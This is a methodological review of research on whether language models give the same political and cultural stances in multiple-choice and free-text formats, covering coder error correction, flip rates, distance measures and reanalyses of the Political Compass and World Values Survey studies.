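In the study by Samway and colleagues, the two human labellers were within one step of each other on 95% of texts, although the study's agreement figures look the worst. The coder agreed with one labeller on 80% of texts and with the other on 62%, while the labellers agreed with each other on 56%. A better coder could hardly improve on that, though a clearer labelling rule might. The labellers disagreed most on the 11 texts by GPT-4o, where they gave the same label to only two.

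Kabir and colleagues found that their model coder disagreed with people mainly on questions about God, homosexuality and abortion, which the survey scores from 1 to 10. The model readily picked a number for a hedged reply, while people struggled to. The kappa of 0.81 between the study's two model coders may be partly due to both readily assigning numbers to hedged replies.

### How coder errors create disagreement

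Suppose every text takes one of two sides and the coder gets the side wrong in a share *e* of them. Let *D* be the true rate of disagreement between a model's multiple-choice and free-text answers. Researchers will observe a disagreement if there is one and the coder is right, or if there is none and the coder is wrong:

observed = *D*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *D*)*e*.

Solving for *D* gives

*D* = (observed − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

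If the observed disagreement rate is 33% and the coder is wrong 13% of the time, the true rate is 0.20 / 0.74, or 27%. If the coder is wrong only 1% of the time, the true rate is 32.7%. Among 100 pairs of answers, the less accurate coder would miss three or four of the 27 real disagreements and wrongly report nine or ten among the 73 pairs that match.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

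- There is no "neither" category.
- The multiple-choice answers contain no coding errors.
- The coder misreads agreement as often as disagreement.
- Its mistakes are unrelated to what the model chose in the other format.
- The error rate from the labelled sample also holds for the rest of the texts.

The 13% error rate implied by Wright and colleagues' 87% accuracy is probably too high, since the coder must sometimes have confused a side with "neither" rather than with the opposite side. It is also imprecise, because a coder that gets 87 of 100 texts right could have a true error rate from about 8% to 21%. The corrected disagreement would be 30% at the lower error rate and 21% at the higher one.

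The formula applies to single answers, not to majorities. If ten essays all disagree with a proposition and the coder has a 13% chance of misreading each one, the chance that it finds a majority in favor is under 0.1%. If the essays really split six to four, random errors reverse the majority about 11% of the time and produce a tie about 27% of the time. So coder errors mostly create false flips on propositions where the model is already divided. The exception is when the coder systematically misunderstands a proposition, perhaps because the wording contains a negation, and would misread all ten essays in the same direction.

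When the coder misreads one side more often than the other, researchers need a more general correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978. Let θ be the true share of texts that agree, *q*₁ the chance that the coder recognizes agreement, and *q*₀ the chance that it recognizes disagreement. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share *p* that the coder labels "agree" consists of real agreement it recognized and disagreement it misread:

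*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If both chances equal 1 − *e*, this reduces to the simpler formula. Unequal errors are a bigger problem because they bias every comparison in the same direction. Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time in both formats, and the coder recognizes 80% of agreeing essays and 95% of disagreeing ones. The coder will label 35% of the essays "agree", and the researchers will report that free text makes the model five percentage points less likely to agree.

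Measuring a coder's error rates once and using them everywhere can reverse the sign of a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for a useless one, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, the value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Mistral Large was judging correctness rather than stance, but a stance coder's errors can also vary. The coder in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* was close to unbiased overall, yet leaned noticeably toward the "against" end on abortion and on texts by Qwen.

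A study that codes unforced replies in both formats should therefore label a sample from each, since a two-line reply and a blog post may be hard to code for different reasons. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the labelled sample. They suggest first labelling about ten texts of each kind, then using the early error rates to decide which kind needs more.

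### Flips, distances and directions

The simplest measure of disagreement is the *flip rate*, the share of propositions on which the two formats produce opposite majority stances. It is easy to explain, but it counts only changes that cross 50%, so a shift from 55% agreement to 45% is a flip while a larger shift from 100% to 55% is not. Researchers also need a rule for ties, which are common with ten templates. The cautious choice is to count a tie as no flip and keep the proposition in the total.

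*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. Wright and colleagues used it on the shares of agree, disagree and neither, comparing the two formats for each proposition and then averaging. It is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the multiple-choice answers to a proposition are 80% agree, 20% disagree and 0% neither, and the free-text answers are 20%, 60% and 20%:

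½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.2|) = ½(0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.6.

A distance of 0.6 means that at least 60% of the answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

If a model flips from agree to disagree on one proposition and from disagree to agree on another, pooling the answers before comparing them could give a distance of zero. Samway and colleagues report the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which also compares whole distributions but on a different scale, so readers can't compare figures from the two measures directly. For the example above, it is 0.31 (in base 2). Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, so a move from "agree" to "neither" counts as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree". The Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used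 on survey options, distinguishes these two moves.

Researchers can use the *sign test* to check whether the changes mostly go one way, which none of these measures shows. If a flip is equally likely in either direction, the probability that all *k* flips go the same way is 2 × (½)*ᵏ*, or about 6% for five flips and 3% for six. For GPT-3.5, Röttger and colleagues found 19 flips from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text and none in reverse, which would happen by chance about four times in a million. A split of 14 to 5 would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

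The sign test treats propositions as independent, which is doubtful when several concern the same topic. It also can't distinguish a real shift from a coder's failure to recognize agreement, although a coder with one known error in 200 texts could hardly have produced 19 flips. A shift from "agree" to "disagree" isn't necessarily a shift from left to right, because agreement is the left-wing answer to some propositions and the right-wing answer to others, so measuring a political shift needs a separate test. For answers on a longer scale, Samway and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each change as well as its direction.

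### The within-format baseline

Two sets of answers will usually differ even if they come from the same source. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition exactly half the time, whatever the format. Two sets of ten answers will then be about 0.18 apart in total variation distance on average. With 100 answers in each set, the expected distance drops to 0.06. It is also smaller when the model is less divided. If the model agrees 90% of the time, two sets of ten will be about 0.10 apart on average. An average distance of 0.15 between formats could therefore be mostly noise or a substantial effect, depending on how many answers there are and how divided the model is.

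To get the most direct baseline, researchers collect two sets of answers in each format, using different templates for each set. They then calculate the distance between the two multiple-choice sets, between the two free-text sets, and between the formats. If the within-format distances are 0.12 and 0.20 and the distance between formats is 0.35, the format probably matters. The sets must all be the same size. Splitting ten existing answers into two groups of five inflates the baseline, because two sets of five from an evenly divided model differ by about 0.25 on average.

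Subtracting the baseline from the gap gives only a rough estimate of the effect of format, because noise contributes less to a large gap than to a small one. A permutation test is more reliable. It pools the answers from both formats, shuffles the format labels many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. If the templates come in pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs.

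In the worked example, with ten answers per format, about 3% of unrestricted shuffles reach a distance of 0.6. A gap that large on a single proposition is therefore not overwhelming evidence, since among 62 propositions on which the model was similarly divided, about two would show such a gap by chance.

Röttger and colleagues report how many propositions drew contradictory answers from different templates within one format. That figure can't serve as a baseline for flips between formats, because one dissenting answer in ten is enough for a contradiction, while a flip requires opposite majorities. Researchers can get a comparable baseline by dividing the templates within each format into two sets and counting how often the two sets' majority answers are opposed.

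### Keeping or dropping "neither"

Many studies leave out answers that take no side, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the multiple-choice answers are 80% agree and 20% disagree, and the free-text answers are 16% agree, 4% disagree and 80% neither. With "neither" included, the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.8. Without it, the remaining free-text answers also split 80–20, so the distance is zero. Both figures are correct. The first shows that the model usually takes no side in free text, and the second shows that when it does take one, it agrees as often as it does in multiple choice.

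Dropping "neither" answers can also create a flip. If nine out of ten essays are balanced and one disagrees, the majority position becomes "disagree" based on a single essay. Researchers who drop these answers should set a minimum number of remaining answers.

If the multiple-choice version has no neutral option, balanced essays widen the gap between the two formats, because the total variation distance is at least the difference in the share of "neither". For GPT-3.5, Röttger and colleagues found that 1.9% of multiple-choice answers and 8.7% of free-text answers took neither side, so the average distance must be at least 0.068.

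Leaving out unusable texts also makes the coder look more accurate. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, agreement between the coder and a person rose from 74% to 81%, and kappa from 0.66 to 0.72, when the calculation excluded texts that either of them had called unusable. These percentages imply that the two disagreed on about 52 of the 200 texts, and that about 24 of those disagreements were over whether the text was usable, so a validation that drops these texts misses nearly half of the disagreements. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested models on German survey answers written by people, also found that models had trouble coding answers with no real content. It warns that model coding could produce very different overall results from human coding.

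How much this matters depends on how common such answers are and whether they cluster. Kabir and colleagues could not classify 4.75% to 7% of free-text answers when the model answered as a German or an American, but could classify all of them when it answered as a Bangladeshi. Dropping a few percent of answers won't overturn a large gap, but it could distort a close comparison between countries. Researchers should report the share of neutral answers, and the distance both with and without "neither". *Templated or fully synthetic?* leaves refusals out of its averages, which is reasonable for measuring which way a model leans, but hides the difference between a model that refuses nine requests in ten and one that never refuses.

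## How often stances change on political propositions

The best-known counts of stance changes come from two experiments on the Political Compass Test, one by Röttger and colleagues and a larger one by Wright and colleagues. Both used models from 2023 and 2024 that are far less capable than current ones, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Few comparable results exist for newer models, and those come from experiments with different designs.

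### The studies before the comparison

All 12 studies in the review by Röttger and colleagues tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. Eight didn't report settings such as the temperature. Only three checked the effect of changing the prompts, rather than repeating the same ones. Most of the 12 placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left. One study dealt with unusable replies by repeating the prompt up to ten times and then picking an option at random.

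Two of the reviewed studies allow a rough comparison of formats because both tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. David Rozado forced the model to choose options and placed it at about −5 on both the economic scale, where negative scores mean left, and the social scale, where they mean libertarian. Shangbin Feng and colleagues let it answer freely, coded its stance, and placed it at about 0 on the economic scale and −4 on the social one. The procedures differed in other ways too, so format is only one possible reason for the five-point economic gap.

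Röttger and colleagues then tested how ten models responded to increasing pressure to pick an option. The final prompt said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick one. Two versions of GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers at any level of pressure. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. Mistral 7B (version 0.1) gave a valid answer every time it was told to pick an option, and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did so 98.4% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the job.

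The paired comparison included only these two models because they gave the most valid answers. The flip rates therefore describe two unusually compliant models, and GPT-4 could have behaved quite differently.

Rewording the opening question moved each model by up to about three points on the compass, even when the options and the forcing instruction stayed the same. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective". The test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump closer together in 2020 than these two positions.

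### Nineteen and 23 flips

Röttger and colleagues ran each proposition through ten multiple-choice templates and ten free-text templates at temperature zero, then compared the majority stance in each format.

| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with options, disagree in free text | 19 of 62 (31%) | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| Disagree with options, agree in free text | 0 | 0 |
| Economic flips that went from left to right | 4 of 6 (66.6%) | 7 of 10 (70.0%) |
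| Social flips that went from authoritarian to libertarian | 11 of 13 (84.6%) | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Propositions with contradictory multiple-choice answers | 23 | 14 |
| Propositions with contradictory free-text answers | 13 | 10 |

(The published results give the political direction only in percentages. The counts in those two rows are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the totals.)

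If flips were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all 23 of Mistral's going the same way would be about one in four million, even lower than the chance for GPT-3.5's 19. If the propositions overlapped so much that the 23 flips carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the chance would still be only 0.2%.

The sign test also makes noise an unlikely explanation for the flips. A model that is undecided on many propositions will give different majority answers in the two formats by chance, but some of those flips should go from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text, and none did. Both models agreed with far fewer propositions in free text. A bias toward agreeing when the options are listed is one of several possible causes.

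The free-text prompts also demanded a clear stance, so both formats pushed the model to take a side. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model allowed to write what it likes would contradict its multiple-choice answers. The rate of outright reversals might well be lower, since some of its essays would take no side.

### Whether the shift was political

Röttger and colleagues conclude that both models were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian in free text, but the evidence for this political shift is much weaker than for a shift toward disagreement. On the economic scale, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur by chance 69% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur 34% of the time. On the social scale, a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur by chance 27% of the time for Mistral and 2% of the time for GPT-3.5.

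An even split is also the wrong benchmark on the social scale, because of the 43 social propositions that Debevc and colleagues identified, agreement counts in one direction on 31 and in the other on 12. Judging by the wording, agreement is the authoritarian answer on the 31, such as "the most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline". A model that disagreed more often regardless of content would move in the libertarian direction on about 72% of its social flips. The observed shares of 85% (11 of 13) and 69% lie on either side of that figure. At a 72% rate, 11 or more of 13 flips would be libertarian about a quarter of the time.

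This reading of the 31 propositions implies that a model that strongly disagrees with everything should land on the libertarian side, but the figure quoted earlier from Debevc and colleagues places it 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end. That looks like a sign error, because in their own tests, telling models to accept each statement's premise raised agreement with propositions about racial superiority and one-party states and moved social scores in the authoritarian direction.

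On the economic scale, agreement is the left-wing answer on nine propositions and the right-wing answer on the other nine. Both models started on the left, so they probably agreed mostly with left-wing propositions, and only propositions they agreed with could flip to disagreement. Less agreement alone would therefore likely move them somewhat to the right. The comparison is good evidence that the two models disagreed more in free text, but little evidence that their politics changed.

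### Contradictions within each format

In multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions, depending on the template. It had only 19 flips, so all of them could have been on propositions where its multiple-choice answers already varied. Mistral contradicted itself on only 14 propositions in multiple choice, so it must have agreed under all ten multiple-choice templates on at least nine of its 23 flips. On at least one proposition, it agreed under all ten multiple-choice templates and disagreed under all ten free-text ones, a difference that averaging over templates would not remove.

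Free-text answers look somewhat more stable, with contradictions on 13 and 10 propositions. Röttger and colleagues warn that this stability could follow from the tendency to disagree, since a model that disagrees with almost everything will rarely contradict itself.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes these results as evidence of low test–retest reliability, but the instability came from changing the wording and format. A retest repeats the same question, and at temperature zero the same prompt should produce the same answer.

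### Six models and 21 personas

Wright and colleagues reused the same 20 templates and added a persona to each, asking the model to answer as someone who was, for example, 65 years old, Danish, upper class or far left. Combining the templates with 21 personas and 62 propositions produced 26,040 responses per model and 156,240 in total. The six models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Zephyr and OLMo. All were small by current standards, and the team compressed them to four bits per weight because it had limited computing power.

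The two formats were less closely matched than in the earlier experiment. The multiple-choice prompts told the model to choose an option and explain it, while the free-text prompts did not require it to take a stance. Any gap between the formats therefore combines the effect of listing options with the effect of requiring a choice.

Without a persona, Llama 3 resembled the two older models. It mostly agreed when given options, but disagreed, refused or stayed neutral more often in free text. Wright and colleagues measured the gap between formats by total variation distance, averaged over the propositions, and found that it depended heavily on the persona. Left-leaning personas had much smaller gaps in all six models. OLMo differed from the other models in that personas barely changed its multiple-choice position, yet its answers varied a lot between formats under nearly all of them. A model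 that barely responds to one part of the prompt can therefore be very sensitive to another.

### Whether the smaller gap shows a left-leaning default

Wright and colleagues take the smaller gap under left-leaning personas as further evidence that models lean left by default. The idea is reasonable because a model barely has to change its answers to play a persona close to its default, so both formats should give similar results. A model playing a far-right persona might choose the label that fits but fail to stay in character over a page of prose.

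If the default were left-leaning and matching it kept the gap small, the gap should also be small without a persona. But Llama 3's gap without a persona was plainly visible, and Wright and colleagues describe left-leaning personas as the exception to a general pattern.

The questionnaire itself offers another explanation. Going by the counts above, a consistent left-libertarian would agree with 21 of the 61 scored propositions and disagree with 40. A consistent right-authoritarian would do the reverse. Suppose a model plays both roles perfectly in multiple choice, then turns half of its agreements into disagreements in free text and leaves everything else alone. The average distance between formats is

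½ × 21/61 = 0.17 for the left-libertarian persona, and

½ × 40/61 = 0.33 for the right-authoritarian persona.

The gap is nearly twice as large for the second persona, even though the model in this example has no political default. It only disagrees more in free text, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral did.

For Llama 3 under the far-right persona, "the responses disagree 90% of the time". This could mean either that 90% of the free-text answers rejected the proposition or that answers in the two formats conflicted that often. If it means the first, a left-leaning default can't fully explain the figure, because even a consistent left-libertarian would reject only 66% of the propositions.

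Adding the negation of every statement to the questionnaire would help settle this, because each persona would then agree equally often and the arithmetic above would no longer favor the left. If left-leaning personas still had smaller gaps, the case for a left-leaning default would be much stronger. Researchers could also check whether the free text a model writes under far-right personas resembles what it writes with no persona, as the default explanation predicts. Refusals would need separate treatment, since a refusal to speak as a far-right person adds to the distance without taking a side.

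The models may still have had a left-leaning default, and their multiple-choice positions in most of the earlier studies suggest that they did. But the size of the gap between formats isn't good evidence for it.

### The same arguments from different personas

A stance doesn't include the reasons for it, so Wright and colleagues also searched about 70,000 free-text responses for recurring arguments, which they call tropes. For each proposition, they separated supporting responses from opposing ones, split them into sentences, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A model then removed groups that contained no argument, such as variations on "I agree with the proposition".

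This left 584 tropes, with a median of 18 sentences each. Together they cover about 20,600 of the text's 570,000 sentences. In an automated check, 92% of the grouped sentences supported their group's trope, but only 47% implied it in a stricter test.

Most tropes appeared in the output of at least two models. On social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike, including the argument that marijuana does less harm than some legal substances and has medical uses. Yet multiple-choice stances often differed sharply between these personas.

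Wright and colleagues conclude that models repeat similar justifications even when their stances differ. The differing stances are the ones that personas produced when the model had to pick an option. Free-text responses that share a justification were normally on the same side, because the method sorts responses by side before grouping them. This overlap fits the idea that personas have less effect on what these models write than on which option they choose. If so, the gap between written and multiple-choice answers would be wider for personas far from the model's usual output.

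### Less controversial questions

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They measured how similar the answers were across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Unlike the earlier work, they found the models relatively consistent on all four.

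The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Moore and colleagues found models more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia, and the Political Compass uses propositions written to divide people. The measures also differ, since an average similarity can be high even if a minority of answers reverse. A flip rate of one in three applies to a particular model and questionnaire, so it would be a mistake to expect the same rate on questions about holidays.

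### Models of 2025 and 2026

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make later models more stable. The closest thing to a paired test on recent models is the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, which covered ten topics in up to three countries. For the seven models with downloadable weights, the multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and were on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases.

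The remaining 29.4% may be close to the 2024 flip rates of 31% and 37% only by coincidence. A flip requires opposite majorities on one proposition, whereas the 29.4% is based on scores on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The two formats also set somewhat different tasks. Coding adds some mismatches too, since people and the three-model jury of coders placed only 80.5% of a sample of texts on the same side.

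This study also found that neither format was consistently more stable than the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted that political framing would have larger effects in free text, but loaded terms such as "illegal immigrants" had larger effects in multiple choice for nine of the ten models. Loaded premises, such as a mention of pressure on public services, had larger effects in free text for eight of the ten.

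The open models' lower reversal rate in free text, quoted earlier as 9.8%, ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model coded the answers. Recent models can also be unstable. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed 20.9% of the time, while neither Claude Haiku 5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite exceeded 0.9%.

For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and had nine models respond to each post under seven prompts. Five prompts were multiple-choice and asked about agreement, support and similar attitudes. The other two asked the model to write either a reply to the politician or a comment to go with the quoted post. Every answer was classified as support, oppose, neutral or unsure, so both formats allowed a balanced response, which the Political Compass doesn't.

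The coding is the weak point. Human annotators checked 35 responses of each kind and accepted the coder's label for 31 replies and 28 quote comments. The result for quote comments is compatible with a true accuracy of 64% to 90%, and the annotators could see the label they were checking, which may have made them more lenient. Coding errors at these rates could produce many apparent conflicts between formats.

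Osman and colleagues also remove unstable cases before describing the models' politics. They drop a post if one method yields support and another yields opposition, or if no two methods yield the same stance. This is a sensible way to find positions that a model takes reliably, but the support rates for each country then leave out the posts on which the format made the most difference.

Debevc and colleagues also used the Political Compass, and compared choosing an option directly with writing an answer first. The small shifts mentioned earlier were toward the left and the libertarian end, whereas in the 2024 comparison free text had moved the economic answers to the right. Together, these results don't support the idea that free text generally makes models more right-wing, though with so few matched prompts they don't contradict each other.

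The comparison of Qwen 3 models with and without their reasoning mode had many more matched prompts. Reasoning moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left on average and made the results less sensitive to the prompt. The typical spread on the social scale was 56% of the spread without reasoning. Because reasoning can also move the position being measured, a more stable result isn't necessarily a more precise measurement of the same position. The two modes also used different temperatures and length limits, which may account for some of the change.

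**Other prompting strategies.** Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, such as the ownership of Crimea and the role of religion in politics, then added a counterargument, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question or changed the language. The stance stayed the same through all of these changes in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. A counterargument changed 45 stances and a reversed question changed 27. After a short counterargument, for instance, GPT-5 went from saying that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring protests to saying that they hadn't been the main cause.

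Many of the prompts name the two possible answers in brackets and many others don't, so this isn't a comparison of formats. It does help interpret the older results, because one of the nine models was the same version of Mistral 7B that flipped on 23 propositions in 2024. Mistral was the least stable, changing its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while GPT-5 changed on nine and Grok-3-mini on five. Models that are sensitive to format are probably also sensitive to other changes in the prompt, though this is untested here. If so, Mistral's flip rate probably overestimates the rate for most newer models.

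*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used only free-text writing tasks, with no multiple-choice questions. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, carried out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 policy propositions, such as introducing an aviation tax. Each model received a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every combination of task and proposition, for a total of 148,302 responses. OpenAI's model wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others did.

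GPT-3.5, by contrast, usually took a side in the 2024 experiment, and in free text it disagreed with many propositions it had accepted in multiple choice. The Swedish study used a newer model, milder propositions, and prompts that are in Swedish and don't require a clear stance. Any of these could explain the difference. Bruinsma and colleagues took their propositions from online voting guides, where voters already choose an answer to each one, so a matching multiple-choice test would be easy to add.

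## Cultural survey questions and the match with human respondents

The political experiments show that a model's answers change with the format, but not which answers to believe. Some researchers have tried to settle this by comparing both sets with people's answers to the same survey. Kabir and colleagues argue that free text is better, because models asked to answer as a German or an American gave answers closer to those of real Germans and Americans when they could write freely.

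The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which have since been superseded. Ten questions came from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared the values of IBM employees in more than 70 countries. Every prompt told the model to answer as a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 52. Only his home city varied between prompts, and it was Berlin, Dhaka or New York.

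### One question in four versions

The table follows the survey's question about God through the four versions, with GPT-4o answering as the man from Berlin.

| Version | What the model is asked | GPT-4o's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original options | How important is God in your life? (10 = very important, 1 = not at all) | 6 |
| Reversed options | The same question (10 = not at all important, 1 = very) | 8, or 3 on the original scale |
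| Forced free text | Opinion on "God is very important in our lives", taking a clear stance | Spirituality can be personal but is no universal necessity |
| Unconstrained free text | The same proposition, with "Feel free to express yourself" | The importance of God is subjective |

Reversing the scale changed the answer from 6 to 3 before free text was introduced. For the last two versions, GPT-4o was again the coder. It read each reply alongside the survey question and picked the number that fit best.

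Kabir and colleagues scored the World Values Survey answers in two ways. The *hard score* is the share of questions on which the model's answer is exactly the survey's answer for that country. The *soft score* gives partial credit. On a question with *q* ordered options, an answer *y*′ earns

1 − |*y*′ − *y*| / (*q* − 1),

where *y* is the survey's answer, and the soft score is the average over the ten questions. (Where respondents pick several items from a list, the credit depends on how many items match.) If the German answer on God were 4, GPT-4o's 6 would add nothing to the hard score and 0.78 to the soft one.

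An exact match is much easier on some questions than on others. Three of the ten questions use a ten-point scale, while the question about trusting other people has two options. Picking at random would give a hard score of about 20%.

### The claim and the printed scores

Kabir and colleagues report how often the original multiple-choice version matched people best, counting each pairing of a model and a country as one case. With English prompts, it came first in 33.3% of cases on the hard score. With prompts in the country's own language, it came first in about 20% on the hard score and 13.3% on the soft score. They take these low shares as evidence against multiple choice.

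The original version is one of four, so it would come first about a quarter of the time by chance. It came first in two of only 15 cases (13.3%). Even if the cases were independent, a result of two or fewer would happen by chance about 24% of the time. They aren't independent, because all 15 use the same ten questions.

Because there are ten questions, the hard score also moves in steps of 10 points, so ties are common. In the printed English scores, the original version has the highest score outright in six of the 15 cases, one more than the reported share implies, and ties for first in another five. Free text beats both multiple-choice versions in only three cases.

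These are the averages over the five models with English prompts, hard score first and soft score second:

| | Original options | Reversed options | Forced free text | Unconstrained free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 44 / 69 | 34 / 71 | 28 / 60 | 32 / 72 |
| Bangladesh | 52 / 73 | 44 / 73 | 46 / 78 | 48 / 72 |
| United States | 34 / 59 | 28 / 55 | 38 / 69 | 40 / 67 |
| All 15 cases | 43 / 67 | 35 / 66 | 37 / 69 | 40 / 70 |

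The original options did best overall on the hard score, but free text led by about three points on the soft score. One step on a ten-point scale is worth 1.1 points, so the lead equals fewer than three steps on a single question. Hedging could explain part of the lead, since a vague reply that the coder places near the middle of the scale is rarely exactly right but never far off.

Switching between a multiple-choice version and a free-text one moved a model's soft score by just under 10 points on average, in either direction. This was only slightly more than the effect of smaller changes within a format. Reversing the multiple-choice options moved the score by about 8 points, and changing the free-text instruction moved it by about 9.

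The claim has more support in two cases. For the United States, all five models had a higher average soft score in free text than in multiple choice, although Llama accounts for much of the difference. For Germany, when the prompts were in German, unconstrained text scored 79 on average, against 63 for the original options and 71 for the reversed ones, and every model scored higher in unconstrained text than with the original options.

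The native-language results add little beyond these German figures. The American columns repeat the English ones. The Bangladeshi columns appear to contain a copying error in the paper's September 2025 version. For all five models, the last three Bengali scores are identical to the first three English scores, shifted by one place. It would be unwise to use the Bengali scores, or the 20% and 13.3% figures partly based on them, until someone has checked them against the original data.

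### The questions changed too

The survey asks how justifiable abortion is, from 1 to 10. The free-text versions replace this question with the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable". Someone who would answer 7 and someone who would answer 1 should both reject that proposition. The coder then has to infer a number from a text that may show only that the number isn't 10.

The question about homosexuality was reworded to the opposite extreme, "Homosexuality is never justifiable". A model that tends to reject propositions in free text, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral did on the Political Compass, will therefore appear stricter on abortion and more tolerant of homosexuality without any change in its views. The God question also changed from "your life" to "our lives", which may be why the reply in the table is about universal necessity rather than the man from Berlin.

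A fairer free-text version would be the survey's own question without the scale: "How justifiable do you think abortion is?"

Kabir and colleagues consider the unclassifiable replies informative. These replies were mostly about God and abortion, and they appeared only under the German and American personas. The team then tried a Filipino persona, found none there either, and concluded that such replies reflect the individualism of secular societies. The idea is interesting, but four countries are weak evidence for it. A better test would be whether Germans themselves decline these questions more often than Bangladeshis do.

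### Hofstede's six dimensions

Hofstede's questionnaire yields six scores per country, one for each cultural dimension. One is power distance, or how far people accept an unequal distribution of power. Each score combines four questions. For power distance it is

35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*,

where *m*₇ is the average answer to question 7 and *C* is a constant. The constants weren't available, so Kabir and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

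They did this in two ways, and both have serious problems. First, they ranked the three countries on each dimension. The constant doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every country. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking will match perfectly one time in six. Kabir and colleagues mark every perfect correlation as statistically significant, although no result can be significant with only three countries. Free text produced 14 perfect positive correlations out of 60, and multiple choice produced seven. This favors free text, but far less strongly than the significance labels suggest.

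Second, they ranked the six dimensions within each country. The constants matter here because each dimension has its own, so leaving them out can change the order. With English prompts, three of 60 correlations were significant, all in free text. The average correlation was higher in free text than in multiple choice for the United States (0.76 versus 0.42) and Germany (−0.08 versus −0.28), but lower for Bangladesh (0.28 versus 0.35).

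The wording of the propositions could have produced the American improvement. The first 14 free-text propositions alternate between calling something "of utmost importance" and calling it "of very little or no importance". Suppose a model treats all 14 things as very important, which is a 2 on Hofstede's scale. The coder might record a 1 when the model endorses "utmost importance" and a 2 when it rejects "very little". Hofstede's formulas would then lower power distance by 35 points and long-term orientation by 40, and raise indulgence by 35, whatever the country. In Hofstede's published figures for the United States, long-term orientation and power distance are the two lowest scores and indulgence is the second highest. If the model's scores on the other three dimensions were tied, these shifts alone would give a correlation of 0.82 with the published figures.

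Nobody has shown that the coder behaved this way. Rerunning the test with each proposition at both extremes would settle it.

### Two other comparisons

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, ran a cleaner test on GPT-4o alone. They took 72 survey questions with two options each and told the model to answer as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It answered with only an option number, with reasons followed by an option, or in free text such as an editorial or a radio interview. The score is one minus the Wasserstein distance. With two options, that distance is the difference between the shares of model and human answers that choose a given option.

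| | Option only | Reasons, then option | Free text | Free texts left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Free-text answers matched human respondents slightly better than bare option choices in all four countries, as Kabir and colleagues would predict. But answers that gave reasons and then chose a listed option matched at least as well. The benefit may therefore come from letting the model reason rather than from removing the options. Kabir and colleagues can't separate these two explanations, because several of their multiple-choice prompts allowed only a number.

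The free-text scores also leave out the 29% to 40% of texts that the coder couldn't assign to either option. It isn't known how these texts would have affected the match with human respondents.

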